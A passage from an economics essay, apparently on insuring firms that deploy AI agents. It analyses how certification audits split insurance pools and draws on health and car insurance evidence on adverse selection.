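If firms will pay up to 200% more, every firm was already insured at $60,000, so the audit adds no cover. It cuts the safe firms' premiums by $1.2 million a year and raises the other firms' premiums by the same amount.

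| Extra that firms will pay | Firms insured before and after | Price before | Certified price | Residual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 40, then 60 | $90,000 | $40,000 | $90,000 |
| 100% | 80, then 100 | $70,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |
| 200% | 100, then 100 | $60,000 | $30,000 | $80,000 |

Splitting the pool therefore repairs one that is failing but shifts costs onto riskier firms in one that is working. Predicting how certificates will affect uncertified deployers would require knowing how many safe deployers already buy AI cover.

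### An audit that makes mistakes

A certified pool can unravel in the same way as an ordinary one. Suppose again that firms will pay up to twice their expected loss, but the audit also passes the whole $60,000 group and half of the $80,000 group. The 70 certified firms now have an average expected loss of about $45,700. The safest group will pay at most $40,000, so it leaves, and the certified price settles at $56,000.

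This audit leaves 80 firms insured, the same number as before. The 50 in the certified pool each save $14,000, while the price for the 30 in the residual pool rises from $70,000 to about $93,300. Of two firms with the same expected loss of $80,000, one can pay $56,000 and the other about $93,300, depending only on whether the audit happened to pass them.

The certified pool could have survived if the $60,000 group had passed but no riskier firms had. Its average loss would then have been $40,000, the most that the safest firms will pay. If even one firm from the $80,000 group had also passed, the average would have risen above that limit and the safest firms would have left.

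An audit can also wrongly fail a safe firm. A $20,000 firm that fails would face the residual price and go uninsured, as it did before the audit existed.

Risky firms have a reason to seek out an inaccurate audit. Dionne and Rothschild (2014), in *Economic Effects of Risk Classification Bans*, describe a model by Browne and Kamiya in which high-risk buyers pay to be assessed if their chance of passing as low-risk is high enough. In the example, an $80,000 firm with an even chance of passing would pay up to about $18,700 to try. Firms that apply for a lax certificate may therefore be riskier than deployers in general.

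### When a split can help everyone

Firms in these examples buy either full cover or none. When insurers can also vary the amount of cover, as in Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, even an imperfect certificate can help some firms without hurting any others. Dionne and Rothschild describe three cases, which Keith Crocker and Arthur Snow worked out in 1986. In all three, as in Miyazaki's and Spence's models, an insurer can use its profit on one policy to cover losses on another.

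In the earlier example, where each firm faced a possible loss of $64,000, careful firms gained from subsidising careless ones only if fewer than about 18% of firms were careless.

1. If more than 18% of firms are careless in both the certified and the uncertified group, the certificate has no effect. Insurers offer both groups the same policies as before.
2. If more than 18% of all firms are careless but fewer than 18% of certified ones are, certified firms gain and nobody loses. Suppose half of all firms are careless but only 5% of certified firms are. Careful certified firms can now buy $48,000 of cover instead of $9,200. Even the careless firms that slipped through gain, since they pay $18,500 for full cover instead of $32,000.
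3. If fewer than 18% of all firms are careless, careful firms were already subsidising careless ones throughout the market. A certificate takes part of that subsidy away from the uncertified group, so both its careful and its careless members lose.

Crocker and Snow also showed that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. A government could arrange the compensation by taxing some policies and subsidising others, even if it knew no more about each firm than insurers do. A later review, *The Theory of Risk Classification* (Crocker and Snow, 2013), distinguishes this potential improvement from an actual one, in which nobody is worse off. Certification by itself does not compensate the losers.

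Compensation is harder if every firm must buy the same full policy. When the accurate audit raised the residual price from $70,000 to $80,000, the residual firms lost $600,000 a year. A flat levy on certified policies could collect only $400,000 before the safest firms gave up their cover again.

Dionne and Rothschild describe another remedy, in which the government gives everyone some basic cover at a single price and lets insurers classify buyers for the rest. The basic cover preserves the subsidy to riskier buyers. They urge extreme caution in applying this idea, partly because a government may not know how much basic cover to provide when classification methods are changing quickly. Tests of AI agents are changing at least as fast as the genetic tests Dionne and Rothschild had in mind.

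The three cases hold only if insurers can sustain subsidies between policies. If every policy must pay for itself and buyers differ only in risk, a certificate that lowers the share of careless firms without excluding them all has no effect. Farinha Luz, Gottardi and Moreira (2021), in *Risk Classification in Insurance Markets with Risk and Preference Heterogeneity*, explain that prices then depend on which levels of risk are present in a group, not on how common each is. Certified careful firms would still get only $9,200 of cover if any careless firms were certified too.

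Farinha Luz and colleagues show that classification matters again if buyers also differ in how much they dislike risk. Firms with different risks then choose the same policy, and its price depends on the mix. In their model, a public signal about risk makes every type of buyer better off, on average across the results that type might get, if and only if the signal is "monotonic". For a pass-or-fail audit, this means the chance of passing must only rise or only fall as risk increases. An audit that rewarded polished paperwork might break this rule by passing very safe firms and large, reckless ones while failing small, careful firms whose risk is in between.

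### Certification as a new risk

The models so far assume that firms know their own risk. If they don't, an audit can take away insurance that they already had. *The Private and Social Value of Information* (Hirshleifer, 1971) describes traders who own claims to corn that pay out in different weather. If someone announces the weather before they trade, those holding the wrong claims become poorer and can no longer insure against the loss. Hirshleifer showed that risk-averse traders would pay a forecaster to keep quiet until they had finished trading.

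Suppose half the deployers are careless and half careful, as in the two-type example, but none knows which kind it is. All buy full cover for $22,400. If an audit reveals every firm's type before they buy, half will pay $32,000 and the other half $12,800. The average price is the same, but each firm now faces a gamble over which price it will get. With wealth of $100,000 and the square-root utility used earlier, a firm would pay about $300 to avoid that gamble.

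The harm is greater if each firm learns its own audit result and insurers do not. Careful firms then cannot prove they are careful, so they can buy only a policy small enough that careless firms will not choose it. A firm would pay about $1,100 to prevent this audit. Dionne and Rothschild make the same point about tests with private results, which expose buyers to both a worse price and losses they can no longer fully insure.

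These calculations assume that nobody can use the audit results to reduce losses. Hirshleifer found that public information has social value when people can act on it, such as by changing what they produce. If an audit found an access token with too many permissions, the deployer could fix it, which might be worth far more than $300. But a firm will also pay for an audit that only lowers its premium. When all 100 firms were already insured at $60,000, each safe firm would have paid up to $30,000 for a certificate that only moved costs onto others.

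Even a firm that knows its current risk may not know what class it will be in next year. Economists call the danger of moving to a more expensive class reclassification risk. In health insurance, it can harm buyers more than adverse selection does. *Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (Handel, Hendel and Whinston, 2015) used data on the medical costs and plan choices of a large employer's staff to simulate a market with two plans, one covering about 90% of costs and the other about 60%.

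When insurers could not use health to set prices, the 90% plan unravelled and everyone bought the 60% plan. Compared with having the 90% plan at its average cost, this was as bad as losing $619 a year. When insurers could sort people into four classes by health, more people bought the 90% plan, but their premiums rose if they fell ill. A person with typical risk aversion and a steady income from age 25 to 65 would have paid $3,082 a year to avoid health-based pricing. The loss was smaller for people whose incomes rose with age, because their premiums were lower when they were young.

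A certified deployer could lose its certificate after changing its model or giving its agent a new task. In the example with a certified price of $30,000 and a residual price of $80,000, its premium would rise by $50,000. An insurer could guarantee the certified price for several years, but it would need to keep the firms that remained safe from leaving for a cheaper rival.

The health figures themselves probably do not apply to AI, because people seldom choose to become ill, whereas a deployer has a good deal of control over how it uses an agent.

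### Why silence can count against a firm

If certification is voluntary, insurers may infer that firms without it are riskier. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained this reasoning in 1981. Suppose a free and accurate audit can prove each firm's expected loss. Firms with expected losses of $20,000 reveal their results to avoid paying the average price, which raises the average loss among the remaining firms to $70,000. The $40,000 firms then gain by revealing theirs too. Eventually, insurers assume that any firm that doesn't reveal its results belongs to the riskiest group and charge it $100,000.

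This process stops early if audits cost money. Suppose an audit costs $25,000 and all 100 firms would buy insurance at $60,000 without one. The $20,000 firms get audited because they then pay $45,000 in total. The price without an audit rises to $70,000, so the $40,000 firms get audited too and pay $65,000. The price without an audit is then $80,000. The $60,000 firms would pay $85,000 with an audit, so they don't get one, and the process stops.

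The $40,000 firms end up worse off than if audits did not exist. They chose to be audited only because going without an audit had become more expensive. Altogether, the firms spend $1 million a year on audits, and no one who was previously uninsured gains coverage.

*From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists other reasons why firms might not reveal everything. Insurers may not know whether a silent firm has any results to reveal, or may fail to draw the right conclusion from its silence. In a new market where few deployers have had an audit, insurers can infer little about a firm's risk from its lack of a certificate.

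A firm may also gain nothing from full disclosure if only one insurer will sell to it, because that insurer could use the disclosed results to charge the most the firm would pay. Ali and colleagues prove that many outcomes are possible with a single seller, from no disclosure to full disclosure, and that some leave buyers worse off than if they could not disclose. This finding may be relevant for now because few insurers sell affirmative AI cover.

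*The efficiency of voluntary risk classification in insurance markets* (Crocker and Zhu, 2021) finds a more favorable result for voluntary tests. In its model, buyers know their own risk but not how an imperfect test will classify them. An optional test is more efficient than either no test or a mandatory one, because the decision to take it helps insurers sort buyers. However, the model assumes the test is free, and the $40,000 firms in the example above lost out because they faced a testing cost.

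### A model of certified AI services

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models professional firms that use AI to do work for clients. Sometimes the AI fails, and staff at competent firms are more likely to catch the error. Clients cannot see which firms are competent. A firm can try to show its competence by pledging to pay a fixed sum if an error gets through and the client can prove it. An insurer takes on part of this pledge and may audit the firm. The pledge serves as a certificate of competence because competent firms expect to pay out less often.

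Bauer looks for a separating equilibrium, an outcome in which competent firms offer the pledge, other firms do not, and neither kind wants to switch. It exists if and only if

k + b_H × D ≤ G ≤ k + b_F × D

D is the size of the pledge, k is the fixed cost of certification, and G is the extra price that clients will pay for competent service. Each dollar pledged has a net cost of b_H to a competent firm and a higher net cost, b_F, to an incompetent one. G must be high enough to make the pledge worthwhile for competent firms but too low to attract incompetent ones.

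In one of Bauer's examples, scaled up to a pledge of $100,000, the job is worth about $83,000 to the client. The AI fails a quarter of the time. Competent firms catch 80% of failures and incompetent firms catch 20%, and clients can prove 60% of the failures that get through. Certification then adds $10,000 to the price of the job. Certification costs a competent firm about $5,100 and an incompetent one about $11,700, so only the competent firm offers the pledge. Bauer chose these numbers for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

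A pledge can separate safer firms from riskier ones only if the firm bears part of it or the insurer audits the firm. If the insurer bears the whole pledge without auditing, it charges both kinds of firm the same, and the pledge does not distinguish them. An insurer with more capital can support bigger pledges, but unless it also audits firms, the extra capital does not widen the range of job values over which any one pledge can separate them.

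When the conditions hold, a certified class is possible but not guaranteed. The same example has a second equilibrium in which no firm offers a pledge, because clients would assume that any firm offering one was incompetent.

The insurer may also have little reason to audit. If it sets premiums by the average risk of the whole profession, it overcharges competent firms, and an audit would end that profit. Bauer finds that such an insurer, acting alone and keeping its findings private, would never choose to audit, although the firms and their clients would benefit from an audit. A rival might win the competent firms by auditing them and charging less, but Bauer takes the insurer's pricing rule as given and does not model this competition.

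Better AI makes a certificate based on human backup less useful. As AI helps firms without skilled staff catch more errors, competent staff add less, and clients will pay less extra for them. Certification is then profitable only on larger and larger jobs. Such a certificate might therefore not last long, even if the insurance behind it is sound.

### Who is left in the residual pool

Insurers put buyers into separate pools partly to encourage them to reduce their risk, according to Avraham, Logue and Schwarcz. A certificate gives some firms a reason to do so. Suppose certified firms pay $30,000 a year and the rest pay $80,000. A firm that qualifies for the certificate by cutting its expected annual loss from $60,000 to $40,000 saves about $50,000 in premiums. It would be willing to spend up to that much each year on safeguards that prevent only $20,000 of losses.

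A firm that cuts its expected loss from $100,000 to $80,000 prevents just as much harm but still fails the audit, so it saves almost nothing. A pass-or-fail certificate mainly gives firms near the pass mark a reason to improve. The riskiest deployers could have little reason to change, even though their improvements may bring the largest gains.

Insurers could avoid this by pricing each safeguard separately. Dionne and Rothschild describe a model by Bond and Crocker in which buyers differ in their taste for a risky activity, such as smoking. If insurers can observe how much of it each buyer does, and all buyers who do the same amount carry the same risk, insurers can charge for the activity. Everyone then buys full cover and chooses an efficient amount of the activity. For AI, the activity might be letting an agent make payments without human approval, but an insurer would have to check this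 throughout the year.

Insurance can also weaken the incentive to improve. In Bauer's model, the more of the pledge firms pass to an insurer, the less they gain from becoming competent. Part of this reduction comes from the loading and remains even if the insurer audits. The rest occurs only when the insurer does not audit, because it then charges competent firms for other firms' errors.

Some firms in the residual pool may drop their insurance instead. Suppose the $60,000 group will pay at most 25% more than its expected loss, perhaps because many of its members are close to judgment-proof, while all other firms will pay up to 100% more. The $60,000 firms will then pay up to $75,000, so they buy cover at the pre-audit price of $70,000. When an accurate audit raises the residual price to $80,000, they leave, and the price for the other 40 residual firms rises to $90,000.

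The number of insured firms stays at 80, because the audit brings in the 20 safest firms as the $60,000 group leaves. But the total expected loss that insurance covers falls from $5.6 million to $4.8 million a year. Dionne and Rothschild mention a proposal by Thomas to judge classification rules by this total, which counts each dollar of expected loss equally, whichever firm causes it. The total seems especially relevant to liability insurance, which also protects the people a firm harms. In Bauer's equilibrium, too, the uncertified firms keep working, and their clients have no pledge to protect them.

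A firm that must carry insurance, because the law or its customers require it, may have to stop using its agent. Suppose every firm must buy cover and an audit raises the residual price from $60,000 to $80,000. A firm with an expected loss of $60,000 and an agent that earns $75,000 a year would stop using the agent, even though the earnings exceed the expected harm. A firm with the same earnings and an expected loss of $80,000 would also stop, but there the harm avoided exceeds the earnings lost. If the audit were precise enough for insurers to charge each firm its own expected loss, only the second firm would stop.

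## Natural experiments in health insurance

Whether an insurance pool unravels depends on how much its members differ in risk and how much extra the safer ones will pay. A theoretical model can't provide these numbers, but economists can estimate some of them from health insurance, because employers and American states have sometimes changed the pricing rule for one group of people but not for a similar group. Economists call such a change a natural experiment because the second group shows roughly what would have happened to the first without it.

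### Harvard's most generous plan

In the early 1990s, Harvard University offered its employees five health maintenance organisations (HMOs), which restrict members' choice of doctors, and a Blue Cross/Blue Shield plan that gave them more choice. Individual coverage cost about $800 a year more in the Blue Cross plan than in an average HMO, but the employee paid only about $280 of the difference. The share of employees in the Blue Cross plan was steady at about a fifth.

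To save money, Harvard began in 1995 to contribute the same amount whichever plan an employee chose, so employees who chose the generous plan had to pay its whole extra cost. Two unions, representing about 3,000 of the 10,000 full-time employees, did not accept the change until 1996. Cutler and Reber (1998), in *Paying for Health Insurance*, could therefore use the unions' members as a comparison group for the first year. The table shows individual policies, in 1995 dollars.

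| | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium of the generous plan | $2,828 | $2,773 | $3,228 |
| Average HMO premium | $2,240 | $1,980 | $1,910 |
| Extra cost of the generous plan to most employees | $361 | $731 | $1,414 |
| Share of them choosing it | 18% | 14% | 9% |
| Extra cost to union members | $361 | $346 | $1,414 |
| Share of them choosing it | 13% | 12% | 5% |

The employees who left after 1994 were 46 years old on average, compared with 50 for those who stayed and 41 for people already in HMOs. Their departure left Blue Cross with an older and costlier pool, and the plan lost money in 1995. Blue Cross raised the premium by about 16% for 1996, and 39% of the members left. The members who left had cost an average of $1,893 each in 1995, while those who stayed had cost $2,648, about 11% more than the average for the whole pool. The plan lost money again, and Harvard and Blue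 Cross closed it for 1997.

The same thing happened to one of the HMOs, BayState, which Blue Cross also ran. BayState cut its premium in 1995 to compete, lost money, and raised the premium by 16% the next year. Two-thirds of its members then left, and they had used 23% fewer services than its average member.

Age explains only part of the sorting. Based on national figures on spending by age, the people who stayed in the generous plan in 1996 should have cost about 10% more than those who left. They actually cost 40% more, so the two groups also differed in ways other than age.

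To estimate the harm, Cutler and Reber had to decide how much more employees should have paid for the generous plan. Ideally, people choose it only if they value it at more than its extra cost. Cutler and Reber assumed, based on other research, that HMOs save about 10%, which made the right price difference about $200 a year for an individual and $550 for a family. Harvard's old price differences were close to these figures, so if the 10% assumption is right, the employees who switched gave up a plan they valued at more than its extra cost.

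Cutler and Reber used the response of enrolment to price to value the loss of the plan at $165 per insured worker, about 4% of what Harvard and its employees had been spending on insurance. Three HMOs later added an option to see outside doctors, which 7% of employees chose in 1997. Allowing for that option reduces the loss to about $100, or 2%. The estimate depends on how much HMOs are assumed to save. If they saved 20%, the right price difference for an individual would be about $400, and some of the switching would have been efficient.

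The new rule also put pressure on insurers, because an employee who chose a plan now paid for any increase in its premium. Cutler and Reber found that Harvard's premiums fell by 5 to 8% relative to what the same insurers charged other large employers in the area, mostly at the expense of insurers' profits. The fall happened once, in 1995, and did not reverse. Harvard gained more from it than its employees lost through adverse selection, but this was not a net gain for society, because lower profits only move money from insurers to Harvard. The evidence on premiums covers just six plans over three years.

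### An employer that kept its subsidy

*Adverse Selection in Health Insurance* (Cutler and Zeckhauser, 1998) compared Harvard with the Massachusetts agency that buys health insurance for about 133,000 state and local employees. The agency's most generous plan also attracted sicker people. Its members had 90% more heart attacks than HMO members, adjusted for age and sex. Its family premium was about $2,500 a year higher than an HMO's, but the state paid 90% of every premium (85% from 1995), so employees paid only about $600 more for the plan.

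About 30% of employees had this plan in the early 1990s, and 27% still had it in 1997. Members who left for an HMO tended to be healthier, since 43% of them came from the lowest-spending quarter of the plan's members. But only about 2% of members moved in a year. The plan thus had much the same mix of risks as Harvard's and did not collapse.

The subsidy weakened competition, because when a plan raised its premium by $1, the employee paid only 10 or 15 cents more. After inflation, HMO premiums fell by 2.9% a year at the agency between 1994 and 1996, compared with 9.7% at Harvard. The agency also managed its generous plan closely. For example, it hired a specialist company to manage mental health care, and spending on that care fell from $25 million to $10 million a year. So the subsidy may not be the only reason the plan survived.

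### A death spiral or an unwanted plan

A generous plan can also shrink because people no longer want it. In *Death Spiral or Euthanasia?*, Pauly, Mitchell and Zeng studied a large employer that stopped paying a fixed amount towards every plan and began adjusting its contribution for employees' risk. This change should have helped the most generous plan if adverse selection had been shrinking it, but they found no discernible effect. They suggest that members of some plans in earlier studies were leaving because the plan cost more than it was worth to almost all of them, not because of a death spiral.

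This explanation fits Harvard only partly. Enrolment in the generous plan had been steady for three years before the price rule changed, and most union members stayed in 1995, when their price did not rise. Cutler and Reber found no remaining downward trend after accounting for price. But about 8% of employees were still in the plan when Harvard and Blue Cross agreed to close it, without testing whether a small group would have kept paying a much higher premium.

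The distinction affects the remedy. Pricing by risk can bring back buyers who left because they were paying for other people's losses, but not buyers who would not want the policy even at a fair price.

### How Blue Cross lost its safer groups

At Harvard, healthier employees left for plans that were open to everybody at the same price. In the 1940s, by contrast, competitors threatened Blue Cross and Blue Shield, then non-profit insurers, by offering lower prices only to safer customers. A separate pool for certified AI deployers would be closer to the Blue Cross and Blue Shield case.

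The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans ("the Blues") started in the 1930s and charged every group in a community the same average rate. Commercial insurers stayed away at first because they expected severe adverse selection and moral hazard. They followed when the Blues succeeded by insuring groups of fairly healthy workers, and by 1950 they had 45% of the market. Commercial insurers used experience rating, setting each group's premium according to its own claims, so a group with few claims could pay less by leaving the Blues.

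*Did Blue Cross and Blue Shield Suffer from Adverse Selection?* (Thomasson, 2002) quotes Robert Eilers's 1963 account of what followed. Some of the largest groups left, the Blues had to raise their rates for the rest, and the higher rates discouraged the good risks that remained. The Blues responded by adopting experience rating themselves. By 1959, 28% of 78 Blue Cross plans still relied entirely on the community rate. Another 17% made exceptions only for national employers, and the remaining 55% allowed or required experience rating for large groups.

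Thomasson tested for adverse selection with a survey of American families' medical spending in 1957. By then Blue Cross and Blue Shield used experience rating for some groups but still charged a community rate to individuals who bought their own cover.

| | Blues, group | Commercial, group | Blues, individual | Commercial, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of household head | 44 | 43 | 51 | 51 |
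| Families with a chronically ill member | 17% | 17% | 22% | 21% |
| Monthly premium | $7.03 | $6.27 | $7.38 | $7.62 |
| Yearly medical spending | $496 | $460 | $559 | $356 |

In both the group and individual markets, families with the two kinds of insurer looked alike. They spent similar amounts in the group market, but in the individual market families with the Blues spent 57% more. The Blues' individual policies were somewhat more generous, which may have led people to use more care. Thomasson doubts that this explains such a large gap.

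A more likely reason is that the insurers chose their customers differently. Commercial companies often required a physical examination before insuring an individual, while the Blues asked only for a statement about health. A Blue Cross official told Congress in 1954 that applicants often knew they were about to go into hospital and left it off the form. The Blues also had to let people who left a job convert their group cover into an individual policy. Those who converted spent $655 a year, compared with $497 for the Blues' other individual customers.

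Thomasson also used a statistical model to separate selection from the effect of having insurance. The results point to adverse selection in the individual market and healthier-than-average buyers in the group market, but the evidence is weak because the terms that measure selection are not statistically significant. The survey also covers only one year, after many Blue Cross plans had changed how they priced large groups. The similar spending in the group market could mean that experience rating had stopped the losses, as Thomasson suggests, or that selection among groups had never been severe.

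The Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans survived but largely gave up the single community price. This history suggests that an insurer covering a pool of uncertified deployers may start classifying its customers by risk before the pool collapses. Safer deployers would then pay less without leaving, and riskier ones would lose their subsidy even though the safer ones stayed.

### New York requires a single price

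In the early 1990s, New York's Blue Cross and Blue Shield plans still charged everyone alike, and argued that competitors were attracting the lower-risk customers. In April 1993 the state imposed the same pricing rule on every insurer that sold to individuals or small employers. The rule, called pure community rating, let prices vary by region and family size but not by age, sex or health.

About 40% of people with individual policies faced premium increases of at least 20%, and Mutual of Omaha raised its rates for single men under 30 by 170%. Over the next two years, enrolment in the individual and small-employer markets fell by 2.4%. But it had fallen by 8.6% in the six months before the law took effect, so the later decline is poor evidence against the law.

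Buchmueller and DiNardo (2002), in *Did Community Rating Induce an Adverse Selection Death Spiral?*, compared New York, which had passed a community rating law, with Pennsylvania, which had not, and Connecticut. Connecticut still let insurers vary small employers' prices by their workers' age and sex. Using national survey data, they measured how coverage changed among people who worked for small firms or for themselves. They then subtracted the change among workers at large firms, which the law did not affect, and compared the results across the states.

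With data from 1991 to 1996, the estimated effect of the law on coverage was zero, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. That rules out a collapse in coverage, but not a fall of about two points. When the researchers extended the data back to 1987 and used only Pennsylvania for comparison, they found a fall of 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant. They gave this result less weight because coverage in the two states had begun to diverge well before the law.

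The insured population in the small-employer market became older in New York, as it would in a death spiral, but in much the same way as in Pennsylvania and Connecticut. Coverage also did not fall more among workers under 40, who should have been the first to leave.

The law seems to have changed what people bought. Among small firms that provided insurance, the share offering an HMO more than doubled after 1993, rising about 24 percentage points more than in the other two states. Buchmueller and DiNardo think healthier buyers moved to cheaper, more restrictive plans, as Rothschild and Stiglitz's theory predicts. If so, adverse selection left people with less coverage but didn't reduce the number insured.

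### New Jersey's shrinking market

New Jersey introduced pure community rating in August 1993, but only for people who bought their own insurance. It also required insurers to accept every applicant. Enrolment in the new programme rose to 186,130 by the end of 1995, then fell to 84,968 by the end of 2001. In *Community Rating And Sustainable Individual Health Insurance Markets In New Jersey* (2004), Monheit, Cantor and colleagues concluded that the market appeared to be heading for collapse.

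The most generous plan fared worst, with its yearly premium for one person rising from $4,245 in 1996 to $10,231 in 2000. A typical HMO's premium rose from $2,702 to $4,001 over the same period. The average age of new customers rose from 41.9 in 1996 to 48.4 in 2002, a larger increase than among people with insurance from an employer. Enrolment in the programme fell by 41% between 1996 and 2000, while individual coverage across the country fell by only 4%, so national trends do not explain the decline.

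These figures look like a death spiral, but Monheit and colleagues declined to call them proof of one because other changes were also driving people out:

- The state made other insurers share an insurer's losses once its claims passed 75% of its premiums. Small insurers responded by charging very little to win customers, and then raised prices steeply. One raised the premium for a plan by 415% in two years, while the average among the largest insurers rose by 20%. Eight small insurers accounted for about half of the enrolment lost between 1996 and 1998.
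- More people could get insurance through a job. Employment grew by about 9% between 1994 and 2000, and in 2000 an employee paid an average of only $486 a year towards an employer's plan.
- The state stopped admitting people to a subsidy scheme that had helped as many as 20,000 of the programme's customers.

The first and third of these mattered mainly before 1998. Enrolment kept falling by about 3% a quarter after that, and adverse selection is a more plausible explanation for this later decline. But the market survived, and a presentation by the Rutgers Center for State Health Policy (2005) reports that enrolment stabilised in 2002.

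### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. Suppose a healthy 30-year-old drops an individual policy after getting a job with health benefits. That person counts as a loss to the programme in New Jersey's enrolment figures, and the remaining members are slightly sicker on average, but the same person still counts as insured in the survey that Buchmueller and DiNardo used. An individual market could therefore shrink badly while statewide coverage barely changed.

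The individual market was also small, making up only about a tenth of private cover in New York in 1988. Buchmueller and DiNardo found that the pool of people with individual policies aged no more than in the neighbouring states, but their main coverage estimates are for small firms, where healthy and sick workers already share a policy. Because dropping a plan would end cover for sick workers too, an employer has a reason to keep it that a healthy person buying alone does not.

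The studies also had different evidence about what would have happened without the law. The New York study compared the state with two neighbours. Monheit and colleagues had no comparable records from a state without community rating, so they could not separate the law's effect from the effects of other changes in New Jersey.

Both studies may therefore be right. Community rating may have pushed healthier people towards cheaper cover in both states, mostly damaging generous plans and the individual market. An insurer that sold only generous policies would have seen a spiral in either state.

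### Compulsory insurance in Massachusetts

Making insurance compulsory provides a different test for adverse selection. If healthy people had been staying out of the pool, forcing them to join should lower the average cost per insured person. If the people outside were reckless and expensive to cover, as under advantageous selection, the average should rise.

In 2006 Massachusetts passed a law requiring most adults to have health insurance or pay a penalty. Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, found that average costs and premiums in the individual market fell significantly after the law, which is consistent with adverse selection. They estimated that reducing adverse selection raised welfare by 4.1% per person, or $51.1 million a year across the state.

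Insurers' markups fell too, so a healthier pool accounts for only part of the drop in premiums. The welfare figure also depends on the economic model that Hackmann and colleagues used to estimate what insurance was worth to the people who joined.

The penalty has to be large enough to persuade people who would otherwise stay out to buy insurance. In a 2013 version of their study, Hackmann and colleagues put the best penalty at $2,190, which was more than Massachusetts charged and would have made coverage nearly universal. In the five-group example where firms would pay 25% extra, the penalty would have to be at least $35,000, the same as the subsidy needed to bring the safest firms back.

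Larger federal subsidies for Americans who buy their own health insurance expired before 2026, which raised the price of staying insured. *Impact of expansive catastrophic plan eligibility on 2026 Marketplace enrollment* reports that, in a sample from 21 states, enrolment among people with incomes above four times the poverty line fell by 35%, from 472,020 to 305,602. It fell less in counties where insurers had always offered cheap plans that cover only very large bills, so some people evidently preferred a smaller policy to none. These totals are evidence about demand but not yet about adverse selection, because they don't show whether the people who left were healthier.

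### When insurers refuse to sell

Commercial insurers in the 1950s often rejected applicants they thought were risky instead of charging them more. Thomasson describes a congressional survey of four health plans from that time. One did not insure individuals, and another required a physical examination and had an age limit of 50.

Hendren's 2013 theory of when no policy can be sold offers an explanation. High risk alone does not prevent a sale. If an insurer knows that every applicant with a certain medical condition has a 50% chance of a loss, it can charge 50 cents per dollar of cover, and people who dislike risk will pay it.

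Now suppose that half the applicants with another condition have a 10% chance of a loss and the other half are almost certain to have one. Each applicant knows which half they are in, but the insurer does not. The average chance of a loss is about 55%, only slightly higher than for the first condition. But at 55 cents per dollar of cover, the healthier half would pay more than five times their fair rate, so they would not buy. The insurer would then have to charge nearly a dollar for each dollar of cover, which would make the cover useless. So it refuses everybody with the condition, including the healthier half, whom it could insure profitably if it could identify them.

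An insurer's refusal to sell can therefore be a sign that applicants know a great deal about their own risk. Hendren examined American markets for long-term care, disability and life insurance, and concluded that the people insurers would reject had enough private information to explain why nobody sold to them. Studies that cover only people with policies may find little adverse selection, because insurers have already turned away the applicants among whom it would have been worst.

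Insurers that exclude AI losses also refuse coverage, though they may do so for reasons other than hidden information, such as accumulation risk. Hidden information would be the more likely cause if insurers rejected deployers whose safeguards they could not check but accepted equally risky deployers whose safeguards they could check.

### What carries over to AI deployers

In several of these cases, insurers' prices left out information that would have helped predict costs. Harvard's insurers knew that older employees cost more, but the university's contribution did not vary with age. Cutler and Reber point out that this had the same effect as if nobody had known about the difference in costs. New York and New Jersey stopped insurers from setting prices by age, and the Blues had chosen not to do so.

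Much of the damage in the health insurance cases came from rules on pricing, which mostly don't apply to commercial AI cover. Those cases therefore probably overstate the danger for AI insurers that collect good information and use it.

An insurer that priced AI cover on revenue and industry alone could still recreate adverse selection. Careful and careless deployers with the same revenue in the same industry would pay the same premium, and a competitor that inspected their agents could take the careful ones, much as commercial insurers took the safer groups from Blue Cross and Blue Shield. Those plans could respond by pricing on each group's past claims. Few deployers have enough AI claims for that, so an AI insurer would probably have to inspect the agents itself.

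Some selection would remain even if insurers could set prices freely. The gap in spending between Harvard employees who left the plan and those who stayed was much larger than their difference in age could explain, and the Blues' individual customers cost far more than commercial customers with the same recorded characteristics. But these people knew their own health from direct experience, which many deployers lack with their agents.

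Deployers also lack some of the protection that limited the harm in health insurance. Harvard paid a large part of every premium, and only 1 to 2% of its insured employees dropped their cover in a year. Most people who left the generous plan moved to another one. Many people who left New Jersey's programme could probably join an employer's plan. A deployer usually pays its whole premium, and if it gives up affirmative cover, it may have only an older policy whose scope is unclear, or no cover at all. Differences in risk like those that moved Harvard's employees between plans could therefore leave some deployers uninsured.

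## Statistical tests and monitoring data from car insurance

In most of the health insurance cases, insurers could not or did not use what they knew about their customers. Car insurers use a lot of this information, including a driver's age, car, neighbourhood, past accidents and often credit history. If adverse selection still occurs, drivers must know something about their own risk that the insurer does not.

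Car insurance is a good place to look for such hidden knowledge. In *Asymmetric Information in Automobile Insurance*, Chiappori (1999) notes that car insurance policies are largely standardised, that researchers can access the information insurers hold, and that company databases may contain several million contracts with precise accident records.

### The positive-correlation test

Theories of adverse selection differ on how insurers compete, but nearly all predict that when people face the same prices, the riskier ones will buy more cover. *Testing for Adverse Selection in Insurance Markets* (Cohen and Siegelman, 2010) reviews the studies that test this prediction. In the positive-correlation test, researchers compare drivers whom an insurer would offer the same prices to see whether those who bought more cover had more accidents. More cover can mean a lower deductible, or a policy that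 pays for damage to the driver's own car as well as harm to others.

The simplest version of the test is an equation:

accidents = α + β × cover + γ × (what the insurer knows about the driver) + error

If β is above zero, drivers with more cover have more accidents than the insurer would predict from its information. Another version of the test uses only what the insurer knows to predict each driver's choice of cover and, separately, their accidents, then checks whether the two sets of errors are correlated. A positive correlation means that drivers who bought more cover than predicted also tended to have more accidents than predicted.

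Researchers need all the information the insurer uses. If they leave out age, for example, and young drivers both crash more and buy more cover, the test will seem to show that drivers have hidden knowledge, even though the insurer already charges young drivers more. Researchers also have to account for differences in deductibles. A driver with a $200 deductible can claim for a $300 dent but a driver with a $500 deductible cannot, so the first will make more claims even if both drive equally well. The usual solution is to count only losses above the higher deductible.

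Even a well-run test cannot separate adverse selection from moral hazard. Suppose that drivers with more cover have 12 accidents per 100 drivers in a year and those with less cover have 8:

| Accidents per 100 drivers | Bought more cover | Bought less cover |
|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 12 | 8 |
| Number if everyone had bought less cover, under pure adverse selection | 12 | 8 |
| Number if everyone had bought less cover, under pure moral hazard | 8 | 8 |

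The insurer can see only the first row. In the second row, which shows adverse selection, risky drivers chose more cover. In the third, which shows moral hazard, the drivers were alike until some bought more cover and became less careful. Chiappori describes moral hazard as almost the same story as adverse selection, but with the causality reversed.

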